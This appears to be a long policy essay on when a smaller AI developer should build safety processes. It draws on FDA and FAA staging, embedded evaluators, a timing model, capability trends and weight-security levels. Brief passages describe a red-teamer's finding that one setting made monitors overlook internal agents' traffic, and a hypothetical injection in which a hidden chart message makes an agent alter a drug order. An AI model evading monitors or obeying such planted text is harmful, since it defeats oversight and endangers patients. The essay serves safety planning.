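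The leaders also need to be far enough ahead for others to learn from them. If the gap is as short as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a fast follower may have only months of the leaders' experience to draw on. Some of the most useful material may never become public, because a company that has written good questions about making a pathogen has an obvious reason to keep them secret.

Of the four arguments, this one best justifies waiting at a company behind the frontier. Hollin can borrow a hacking test and a framework instead of creating its own. It does need people who can use them, but for a company with weak models that probably means one or two good testers and some paid outside help.

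### Rules written too soon

A company that builds safety processes early has to decide what to look for before it knows which dangers its models will pose. Engine objected that certifying a model's safety before training it would be "guesswork at best", because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It also called SB 1047's thresholds arbitrary because they reflected what was possible in 2024, and wanted the law to target harmful outputs and high-risk uses instead. The R Street Institute coalition likewise thought it unreasonable to demand guarantees against misuse before training had begun. These objections were to a law, but a company can make the same mistake in its own policy.

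Karnofsky argued more generally in a February 2026 post that rigid commitments can divert safety staff from more useful work, encourage companies to comply with the letter of a promise while missing its purpose, and provoke a backlash. That month Anthropic, where he works, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so he had an interest in the question. He does not advocate waiting, and had earlier proposed starting with a rough version.

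All three problems could easily arise at a company like Hollin. Suppose it promises in 2027 to give every new model a certain biology test and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. By 2029 the real danger is hacking, but Hollin's two testers still spend a month on biology before each release. An engineer with a deadline can keep the promise by running the test once, without trying to get the model's best performance. And if a harmless model scores 61% because the questions leaked into its training data, the sales team loses a contract, and fewer people will listen the next time the testers ask for a delay.

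There is a good case for waiting to write detailed rules until there is evidence to base them on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that safety and security policies should be informed by demonstrations of what models can do, which is how capability thresholds are supposed to work. But a company can't observe a dangerous ability without testing for it, so it needs testers before it writes the rules.

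An early process doesn't have to be rigid. METR notes that developers may update their frameworks as they learn more about the risks and get better at testing. When METR compared twelve frameworks, OpenAI's was in its second version and Google DeepMind's was in its third. A company can also hire testers and give a committee the power to delay a release without publishing any thresholds. The testers can then choose different tests for each model, and the committee can act on a danger that nobody predicted.

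This reply is a good argument against putting off the staff and the committee, but a weaker defense of early promises. A company that can change its threshold whenever it likes may well do so just as a valuable model crosses it. A rigid threshold would prevent that, but would bring back the problems Karnofsky describes.

A company can avoid some of these problems by setting strict rules for who makes decisions while keeping the criteria flexible. It could require that any change to the policy come with published reasons and be approved by someone with no commercial interest in it. In 2027 a company like Hollin could give its release committee a binding veto and leave the hacking threshold blank until its testers have some idea which scores indicate danger.

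## The case for building in stages or sharing the work

A company like Hollin can give a committee a veto in an afternoon, but it would need years to build defenses against a foreign intelligence service, so it has no reason to start both at the same time. The middle position is to build now whatever takes a long time, postpone whatever the company can add quickly, and buy or share whatever a small company can't sustain alone.

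### Sorting the parts

Current risks and running costs matter as well as build time. Some quick parts are worth having now because the current product can already hurt people, and some slow parts would cost too much to run for years before they were useful. The table rates seven parts for a company with about 40 engineers. An asterisk marks a judgment, and everything in the last column is also a judgment.

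| Part | Time to build | Cost to keep | When it becomes useful | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named accountable officer | Days to appoint, a year or more to gain authority* | Low* | At once* | Appoint now |
| Incident reporting | Weeks to set up, longer for staff to trust it* | Low* | At once* | Build now |
| Access controls | Weeks to months* | Moderate* | At once* | Build now, tighten later |
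| Basic test suite | Weeks, using public tests* | Low to moderate* | At once* | Build now, keep replacing |
| Expert red-teaming | Weeks, once experts are available | High for each exercise* | Before a riskier product or model* | Buy when needed |
| Human trials | Months* | High for each trial* | When cheaper tests can't rule out danger* | Postpone or pool |
| Defense against state attackers | Years | Very high* | When the weights are worth a state's effort* | Plan now, pay later |

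The officer is the easiest case. Hollin can name one this week, but colleagues will take the officer's objections seriously only after she has won a few disputes, and she can't start earning that credibility until she is appointed.

Incident reporting also has a quick part and a slow one. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the largest developers support, uses the term for one-way notices after an incident, typically from a company to an authority. Hollin can't send such a notice until a nurse or an engineer has told it about the failure, so it first needs an internal channel, which people will be slow to trust.

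Access controls are easiest to add while few people have access. If every engineer can copy the weights for two years, they will write tools that depend on that access, and somebody will have to rewrite those tools when the company restricts it. The same controls should cover the company's own AI agents, which may hold more passwords than any employee.

A basic test suite at Hollin could consist of past medication errors and a few public hacking tests. Red-teaming, in which experts try to break a system, takes more skill than a small company probably has, but it needn't take long. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities.

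Human trials are the best step to delay, because the result applies to a model that Hollin may replace within months. The company could write the protocol in advance and run the trial only if a cheaper test gives a worrying score.

Stein-Perlman's "optionality" is the obvious compromise for defense against state attackers. Hollin could put off paying for hardening but keep its weights on a few machines from the start, which would make the hardening easier later.

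### How the FDA staged its manufacturing rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a staged system since 2008. Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. The FDA says Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand.

A company selling a drug has to follow manufacturing regulations, known as Part 211, that cover everything from the building to the expiration date. In 2008 the FDA exempted most drugs made for Phase 1 trials, reasoning that some of those rules suit large, repetitive commercial batches. One such rule requires validation, or proof that a process reliably gives the same product. A company that makes one small batch and then changes the recipe gains little from that proof.

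Several duties apply from the first volunteer. Federal law still treats a drug as adulterated if its maker doesn't follow good manufacturing practice. Before the trial, the company must tell the FDA how it makes the drug and normally wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the study. An ethics board must approve the trial, and volunteers must give informed consent. If the drug is suspected of causing an unexpected reaction, the company must tell the FDA within seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days if it is otherwise serious.

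The FDA's 2008 guidance recommends that makers of drugs for Phase 1 trials meet the legal standard through trained staff, written procedures, controlled equipment, laboratory tests, complete records and quality control that is independent of production. In a very small operation, one person may both make the drug and approve the batch. In that case, the FDA recommends that another qualified person who had no part in the manufacturing review the records periodically.

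The exemption ends once the company supplies the drug for a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial, or once the drug is lawfully on the market. After that, the company must follow the full rules even when making the drug for a new Phase 1 trial.

Hollin could copy much of this. Starting with its first pilot hospital, it would write down how it tests a model, keep the results, report harm and have someone outside the training team review the evidence. It could put off elaborate proof that its tests are repeatable, since it will soon change both the tests and the model. It could also tie each stage to the number of people exposed, for instance by requiring outside red-teaming before it expands from three hospitals to thirty.

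The comparison has two weaknesses. A drug maker knows how many doses it has made, but an AI company can go from 80 users to 8 million without making anything new, and a thief with the weights can ignore the stages. Drug makers also have a regulator that can stop them. If Hollin sets its own stages, its sales team will have reasons to argue that the next one hasn't begun, so here too someone with no commercial interest in the decision should decide whether it has.

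### How aviation scales the same system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead requires small operators to build nearly all the same parts of a safety management system as large ones, but lets them make those parts simpler. The system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the solution worked. US airlines have needed one since 2018. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter operators, commercial air tours and some aircraft manufacturers. It gave existing charter operators until May 2027, but a company applying for a new charter certificate needs the system from the start.

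The system has four components at every size: a safety policy, risk management, checks on whether the controls work, and training and communication. The FAA wants each to fit the organization's size, scope and complexity. A large airline might employ a safety department and analyze data from thousands of flights. A charter company with three planes could list its hazards in a spreadsheet and review them at a monthly meeting. Both must analyze the risks before they introduce a new system or procedure, and must keep their safety monitoring results for at least five years.

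When an operator's only pilot does all the safety-related work alone, the rule drops requirements that depend on having colleagues, such as a confidential reporting system for employees. The pilot must still look for hazards, control them and keep records.

Each operator also needs an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety even if others do the daily work. This is a demanding standard for an AI start-up. A "head of safety" who can't hire a tester or stop a launch wouldn't meet it, and at a company like Hollin the accountable executive would probably have to be the chief executive.

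Aviation is the better model for the first four parts in the table, because Hollin's product is already in use and a small version of each part can prevent harm now. The drug rules fit human trials and heavy security better, since a small version of these may be nearly useless. Hollin would learn almost nothing, for example, from a three-person uplift trial.

Small air operators fly aircraft that a manufacturer has tested and the FAA has certified, so their own safety systems can deal mainly with operations. Hollin trains its own model, so it has to do the manufacturer's work as well as the operator's. A company that builds on someone else's well-tested model could justify a much simpler safety process.

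### What developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel through which developers share safety information. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*).

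The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and have used the agreement to develop test datasets for dangerous biology and hacking prompts. The Forum also plans to share tools too sensitive to publish, which could include the pathogen questions that companies have reason to keep secret.

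But Hollin isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier companies, so a hospital software firm may wait a long time. Shared warnings also wouldn't replace Hollin's own reporting. The Forum (2026) argued in an issue brief that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that combining them could produce mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

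*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reporting by The Information that the three companies plan to launch the authority by early 2027. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors. A small company would benefit from knowing which auditors are competent, but it might benefit less from testing standards that its three richest competitors wrote for themselves.

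Small companies could also pool some work. For example, several companies running uplift trials could share one control group, whose members do the task without a model, if the trials used the same task at about the same time. Each company would still have to test its own model on its own group of novices.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly through a remote connection, shortly before release. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments partly because many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which remote evaluators can't easily see.

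In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. On November 16 OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The OpenAI terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But it takes no payment, can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee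 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program doesn't meet that promise. Researchers told NPR much the same.

Even with deep access, an evaluator may not be able to publish its evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Such redactions keep a good deal from the public, but the company being assessed can still read everything, and a company like Hollin would hire evaluators mainly to learn about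 its own weaknesses.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also propose stages for outside scrutiny, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The top two aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They count any model within a year of the best as frontier, so their baseline would cover many sub-frontier developers.

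### Are there enough evaluators?

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organizations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and that evaluators may have to take staff off other work. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, or two person-years for one client (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It runs on donations, so Hollin can't simply outbid those companies for its time. In late 2025 METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. Demand will rise further as the six companies under the White House accord hire outside auditors.

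This order of priority is probably right for the public. An hour of METR's time does more good at a company with the strongest models in the world than at one whose model scores near zero on every hacking test. But it means a sub-frontier developer can't plan on getting the best evaluators at short notice. If its next model is unexpectedly dangerous, the developer will have to wait behind richer companies. Hollin can hire an ordinary security firm to attack its servers and a hospital pharmacist to look for dosing errors. It should find out now who would test for the rarer dangers and how long they would need.

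Access is less of a problem for a willing company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks. Hollin can fix both problems by giving its evaluator the unrestricted model, the logs and an engineer to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues list the burdens of providing such access as vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and time from engineers, lawyers and managers, though they expect much of this to overlap with ordinary onboarding.

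Independence is harder to secure, because a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can choose a lenient one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Even a small company can put those two terms in a contract. The letter also calls for several evaluation organizations at each company, which Hollin probably couldn't afford.

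### Who acts on the findings?

Outsiders can find a flaw, but someone inside has to understand it, fix it and check the fix. In METR's March pilot, for example, changing one setting made Anthropic's system misclassify traffic from its internal agents, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. At a company with no safety staff, the outsider might have nobody to ask about the setting or to hand the problem to.

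Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who visits for six weeks can assess those controls but can't respond to alerts after leaving. Apollo, which gains work from embedded assessments, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

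This objection rules out outsourcing all safety work, but it doesn't mean a company needs a large team. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. At a company of Hollin's size, that employee and one or two testers may be enough.

Suppose a security firm tells Hollin nine days before a launch that a message hidden in a patient's chart can make the agent change a drug order. A tester has to reproduce the attack, work with the engineers on a fix and try variations the security firm didn't think of. If that takes three weeks, the officer has to be able to delay the launch.

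## When to start: lead time, warning and the cost of being late

In that example, Hollin has nine days' notice and needs three weeks, so it is twelve days late. The same subtraction applies to a whole safety process, but the gap may be months or years, and nobody knows the deadline in advance.

Much of the disagreement about building early is about a few estimates: when the company will need the process, how long it takes to build, what it costs to maintain until then, and how much harm follows if it isn't ready in time. Two people can agree that a stolen model would be a disaster and still disagree about when to start, because one thinks good security takes three years to build and the other thinks Hollin could buy it in six months.

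### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how these estimates fit together. It is only an illustration, and it uses invented numbers.

Suppose Hollin will need a process T months from today. It doesn't know T, but it has an estimate, F(t), of the chance that the need will have arisen by month t. The process takes L months to build. Each month that it is ready before it is needed costs c, mostly in salaries and slower work. Each month that it is needed but not ready adds k in expected harm.

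Now suppose Hollin plans to be ready at month t and considers putting this off by a month. If the need hasn't arisen by then, which has a probability of 1 − F(t), Hollin saves c. If the need has already arisen, which has a probability of F(t), Hollin loses k. Delay pays as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected loss, so the best date is the one where they are equal:

c × (1 − F(t)) = k × F(t), which gives F(t) = c / (c + k).

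Hollin should start building L months before that date, at t − L. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, c / (c + k) is one tenth. Hollin should then have the process ready by the date when it thinks there is a 10% chance that it already needs it, which is well before the average date of need.

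Say it is January 2028, and Hollin's engineers expect one of their models to cross the company's hacking threshold between 12 and 36 months from now, with every date equally likely. A tenth of that 24-month window is 2.4 months, so there is a 10% chance that the model will cross the threshold by month 14.4, and Hollin should be ready by then. If the safety process takes six months to build, Hollin can wait 8.4 months before starting. If it takes 20 months, Hollin should have started 5.6 months ago.

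Hollin can no longer be ready by the best date, month 14.4, but waiting longer would add to its expected cost. Measured in months of upkeep, the expected cost is 10.8 for being ready at month 14.4 and 17.3 for starting the 20-month build today, which leaves a one-in-three chance of being late. Aiming for the average date the process will be needed, month 24, costs 30. Having a finished process today would cost less than that, even though Hollin would pay for an average of 24 idle months.

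By the same figures, Hollin should be willing to pay up to the cost of 6.5 months' upkeep to shorten the build from 20 months to 14.4.

### What moves the date

Changing one estimate at a time shows which disagreements matter most.

| Assumption | Be ready by month | Start a 6-month build | Start a 20-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.4 | In 8.4 months | 5.6 months ago |
| A month late costs only three times a month early | 18 | In 12 months | 2 months ago |
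| There is a 50% chance that the need never comes | 16.8 | In 10.8 months | 3.2 months ago |
| The process prevents only a ninth of the loss | 24 | In 18 months | In 4 months |
| The need could come at any time from month 6 to month 42 | 9.6 | In 3.6 months | 10.4 months ago |

The quality of the process makes the largest difference. Only the harm that the process would prevent should count toward k. If the process prevents a ninth of a loss of 9, being a month late is as bad as being a month early, and Hollin should aim for month 24. If it prevents nothing, Hollin should never build it. So someone who thinks that practice on weak models teaches little, or that most early process is compliance theater, can accept the rest of the model and still want to wait.

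Being able to delay a release also lowers k. A company that holds back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready loses sales, but it doesn't expose the public to the model. Delay does little to prevent theft of the model, and it works only if someone at the company has the power to order it. A release committee with that power makes most of the other work less urgent, which is a good reason to set it up first.

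Comparing costs also favors setting up the committee early. If a month of needing the committee and not having it costs 99 times as much as a month of keeping it before it is needed, Hollin should have it working by about month 12.2. If its members need a year to gain real authority, Hollin has about a week to appoint them.

Defenses against a foreign intelligence service are a harder case, because they take so long to build that the company should start early, but their high upkeep is a reason not to have them ready too soon. Stein-Perlman proposes doing the slow preparation now and putting off the daily burden. This is attractive because it shortens the company's remaining lead time before it has to take on most of the upkeep.

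The need may also never come. If there is a 50% chance that it will, the best date moves by only 2.4 months. At 20% it moves to month 24, and below 10% Hollin shouldn't build in advance at all. Many sub-frontier developers could plausibly believe that their chance is below 10% for biological weapons, though probably not for hacking.

Hollin can also pay to shorten L, within the limits that Dierickx and Cool describe, and it can misjudge L. If the six-month build is equally likely to take two months or ten, Hollin should start in 6.8 months instead of 8.4. A company that has never built such a process probably can't estimate L well, so it has reason to start somewhat sooner than its best guess suggests. Observed lead times vary widely between industries and between the parts of a process.

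### Why uncertainty usually favors waiting

The model assumes that Hollin will eventually pay for the build. But if Hollin might never need it, waiting could save the entire cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) call this advantage the option value of waiting for better, though never complete, information.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a widget factory that costs $800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

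A more uncertain price makes waiting more attractive, because a firm that waits avoids the bad outcome, however bad it is, and can still profit from the good one a year later. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm may do best by waiting until the benefits are twice the cost.

But this argument applies only when the firm can't recover the expense and waiting doesn't cost much. In Pindyck's example, a factory that cost less than $642 would be worth building at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the value of the information. At Hollin, the argument is strongest for a custom security system, which nobody else would buy. It is weaker for a tester, who can work on the product if the models stay harmless. Pindyck notes, however, that the costs of hiring, training and firing make spending on staff partly irreversible.

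In the timing model, by contrast, uncertainty favors an earlier start. When the window for the need widens from months 12–36 to months 6–42, the average stays at month 24, but the ready date moves from month 14.4 to month 9.6. The results differ because the firm in Pindyck's example may learn that it should never have built the factory, while Hollin will need the process eventually, and being late does nine times as much harm as being early by the same amount.

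### How long builds change the answer

Pindyck's factory takes no time to build, so a firm can build it on the day good news arrives and loses little by waiting. If the factory took eight years to build, a firm that waited for good news would have to go without it for the next eight years.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) worked out the consequences for a company like an electric utility. Demand grows at an unpredictable rate, and the utility pays for both idle capacity and shortages, much as Hollin pays c and k. With a build time of one year, more uncertainty made the utility invest later and build larger plants. With a build time of eight years, uncertainty had much less effect, and for plausible numbers more of it made the utility invest slightly earlier and build smaller plants. According to the paper, Bar-Ilan and Strange had reached a similar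 result about timing in 1996, using a more standard investment model.

Later work supports the reversal only under some conditions. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* modifies the 1996 model and finds that uncertainty discourages investment when lags are short. When lags are long enough, more uncertainty discourages investment up to a point and encourages it beyond that. In *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), more uncertainty always delays investment, however long the build takes, because the model's equations separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the lag.

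This research therefore gives only weak support for building early just because the future is uncertain. Bar-Ilan and colleagues found that uncertainty sped up investment only slightly, even when projects took eight years to build, which is longer than most estimates for any AI safety process. The research better supports the more modest claim that the longer a process takes to build, the less a company gains by waiting for the uncertainty to clear.

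The kind of uncertainty a company faces matters at least as much. A later paper, *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992), distinguishes uncertainty that a firm can resolve only by doing the work from uncertainty that resolves whether or not the firm acts. Suppose a project will be worth $2.80 when finished, and its first phase costs $1. There is a 50% chance that this finishes the project and a 50% chance that it needs another $4. Starting is worth $0.40 on average, because the firm can give up if it turns out to need the other $4. Finishing in every case would lose money, since the average cost would be $3. The firm should start now because it would learn nothing by waiting.

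In Pindyck's other example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year. Starting now earns $0.20. Waiting and building only if the cost falls earns $0.60 on average, because the firm learns the cost without doing any work.

Karnofsky thinks companies discover which safety methods are practical by using them, so waiting won't reduce the uncertainty, just as it wouldn't for the unfinished project. LeCun thinks the important uncertainty is about what future AI will look like, which Hollin will learn from the news without any effort of its own. Each is probably right about a different part of the work. Hollin will only find out how well its own staff test models, and whether its engineers will report mistakes, by trying, but it can learn which dangers matter most and which tests work partly by watching richer companies.

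The $1 first phase is also a good example of a small start. One tester and a few public tests cost little, and the results show whether the rest of the process is worth paying for.

### How much warning companies get

Hollin could also start building when it sees a sign of danger, instead of planning by date. If the build takes six months and the sign comes six months before the process is needed, Hollin wastes nothing and is not late. But each month less of warning adds 9 to its losses. With the numbers above, waiting for a sign leads to smaller losses than planning by date only if the sign comes at least 4.8 months ahead. For the 20-month build, the sign would have to come about a year and a half ahead.

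Recent evidence suggests that warning times are getting shorter. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

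Suppose a model becomes dangerous once its time horizon is eight times what it is today, which takes three doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the company has 21 months, just enough to build safety processes that take 20 months. If each takes 3.6 months, the company has less than 11 months, and even if it starts today it will finish more than nine months late. Real thresholds don't correspond neatly to time horizons, but the same arithmetic applies to any ability that improves at these rates.

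The measurement of the faster rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

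It is less clear whether the trend describes ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, companies have more time before AI can run a messy research project. Hacking may be more like the benchmark tasks, though, because an attacker can check whether an exploit works and try again.

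According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speedup. But METR says much of the redacted evidence behind its conclusions had several plausible interpretations.

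Even forecasters who follow AI progress closely find it hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated one model at about 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 by December, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is close to her first guess, though not strictly comparable because METR had switched to new, harder tasks. Her central estimate more than quadrupled in under two months, and the later one may well have been less accurate. Hollin's engineers should probably use a wide window for T.

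A single ability could also develop faster than the general trend. Suppose, for illustration, that hacking ability arrives seven months earlier than Hollin's engineers expected, and the whole window moves earlier with it. Hollin would then have to be ready at month 7.4. It could wait only 1.4 months before starting a six-month build, and it would already be more than a year late to start a 20-month one.

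Sub-frontier developers have the advantage of warning, because when a leading model shows a dangerous skill, they learn that the skill is possible before their own models have it. If Hollin trails by ten months, in line with Bengio and colleagues' estimate of less than a year, it has enough warning for a six-month build but only half of what a 20-month build needs. The warning is also unreliable, because a company that trains on unusual data may reach a particular skill sooner than its general ranking suggests.

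### When the sign is ambiguous

Anthropic's experience suggests that the need for safeguards may not arise on a definite date. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the weapons risk was low. Karnofsky reported in February 2026 that, more than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had run a well-funded randomized trial, but the results weren't yet public. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models.

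The model's T could therefore be the date when a company can no longer rule out danger, or the date when it can show that the danger is real, and these may be years apart. Under a framework like Anthropic's, the earlier date counts. A company that plans for the later one will think it has much more time than its own policy allows. Companies also can't expect a clear warning, because the evidence that a process is needed may be test results that people interpret differently.

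Anthropic may have spent a great deal on a risk that was low all along, as people who favor waiting can fairly point out. But at k = 9, Hollin should be ready when there is a 10% chance that it needs the process, and the evidence will usually be weak then. Most companies that follow the rule will, for some time, protect a model that turns out not to need it.

Karnofsky also described what happens when safety work needs far more time than a company has. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Its framework seemed to call for protection against state-backed attackers by then, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Under the timing model, such a company should start at once, because each month of delay does substantial harm. In practice, he wrote, the urgency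 that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. The goals were so daunting that staff could only try long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline would move.

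## How long safety processes take to mature

The six-month and 20-month builds in Hollin's plan are made up, and Anthropic's trouble with state-backed attackers suggests that a real build can take longer than either. Some parts of a safety process need years to mature, others don't, and for several nobody can say yet. Advocates of building early often say that safety processes in general need years.

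The confusion over how long safety processes take to mature comes partly from people defining maturity differently. Some count a process as mature once it exists on paper, with staff named and a procedure written. Others wait until it catches the problems it is meant to catch and the company acts on them. Hollin can check some processes in an afternoon, for example by hiding a dosing error in a test version of its agent and seeing whether the testers find it. It has no such check for defenses against a foreign intelligence service, because a theft by skilled spies may leave no trace.

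### Five levels of weight security

RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and described the five levels usually used to measure the security of model weights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, access logs, a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
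| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

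Hollin could reach SL1, and probably SL2, mostly by buying ordinary products and setting them up properly. RAND advises companies at SL1 against building their own security tools, which tend to introduce more vulnerabilities than they fix. SL3 is harder because the company has to assume that an attacker already works there, or knows of a software flaw that the vendor doesn't. It must then stop most of its researchers from handling the weights directly, which changes how they work.

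RAND said that SL5 was impossible in 2024 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. It said some of the work might take years, but not how many years SL5 would take. It generally recommends finishing one level before paying for the next. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures from the higher levels immediately, which is close to Stein-Perlman's advice.

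Completing the list doesn't guarantee that the security works. A company can adopt nearly every measure and still lose its weights because an engineer left an extra copy on a poorly protected server. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a company could spend ten years on the SL5 measures without getting the protection SL5 is meant to provide.

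### Estimates and progress since 2024

Later estimates of how long SL5 would take are more specific. In 2025 Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, wrote that if the United States' security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do so. The think tank IFP published Nevo's plan for a government-led sprint of two to three years, which would include data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, estimated that the research and development would take up to five years.

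The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to give American AI companies the option of SL5. In May 2025, its co-leader said in *Security* that the group hoped to do this within three years, and that the industry was probably about three years late (Thiergart, 2025). *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, gave the target as 2028 or 2029 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Ten months of work had therefore brought the goal little closer, though the group had also learned more about what the goal involves.

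The draft calls for years of preparation, after which a company should be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The preparation includes building shielded facilities, buying hardware and learning to vet staff. Chip makers take years to add security features, so customers have to ask for them while the design is still open. Hollin is too small to influence a chip's design and will have to wait for the features that larger customers demand. It can save some time by choosing a data center that it could later isolate.

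These estimates agree partly because they come from overlapping groups. The task force uses RAND's definitions, and three security executives, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, appear in the acknowledgments of both documents. None of the estimates is an observed lead time, since nobody has finished an SL5 system for frontier AI.

Progress at the lower levels is easier to see. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. If both are right, the companies advanced about one level or less in a year. But both are outsiders' judgments, and they may have used different standards for reaching a level.

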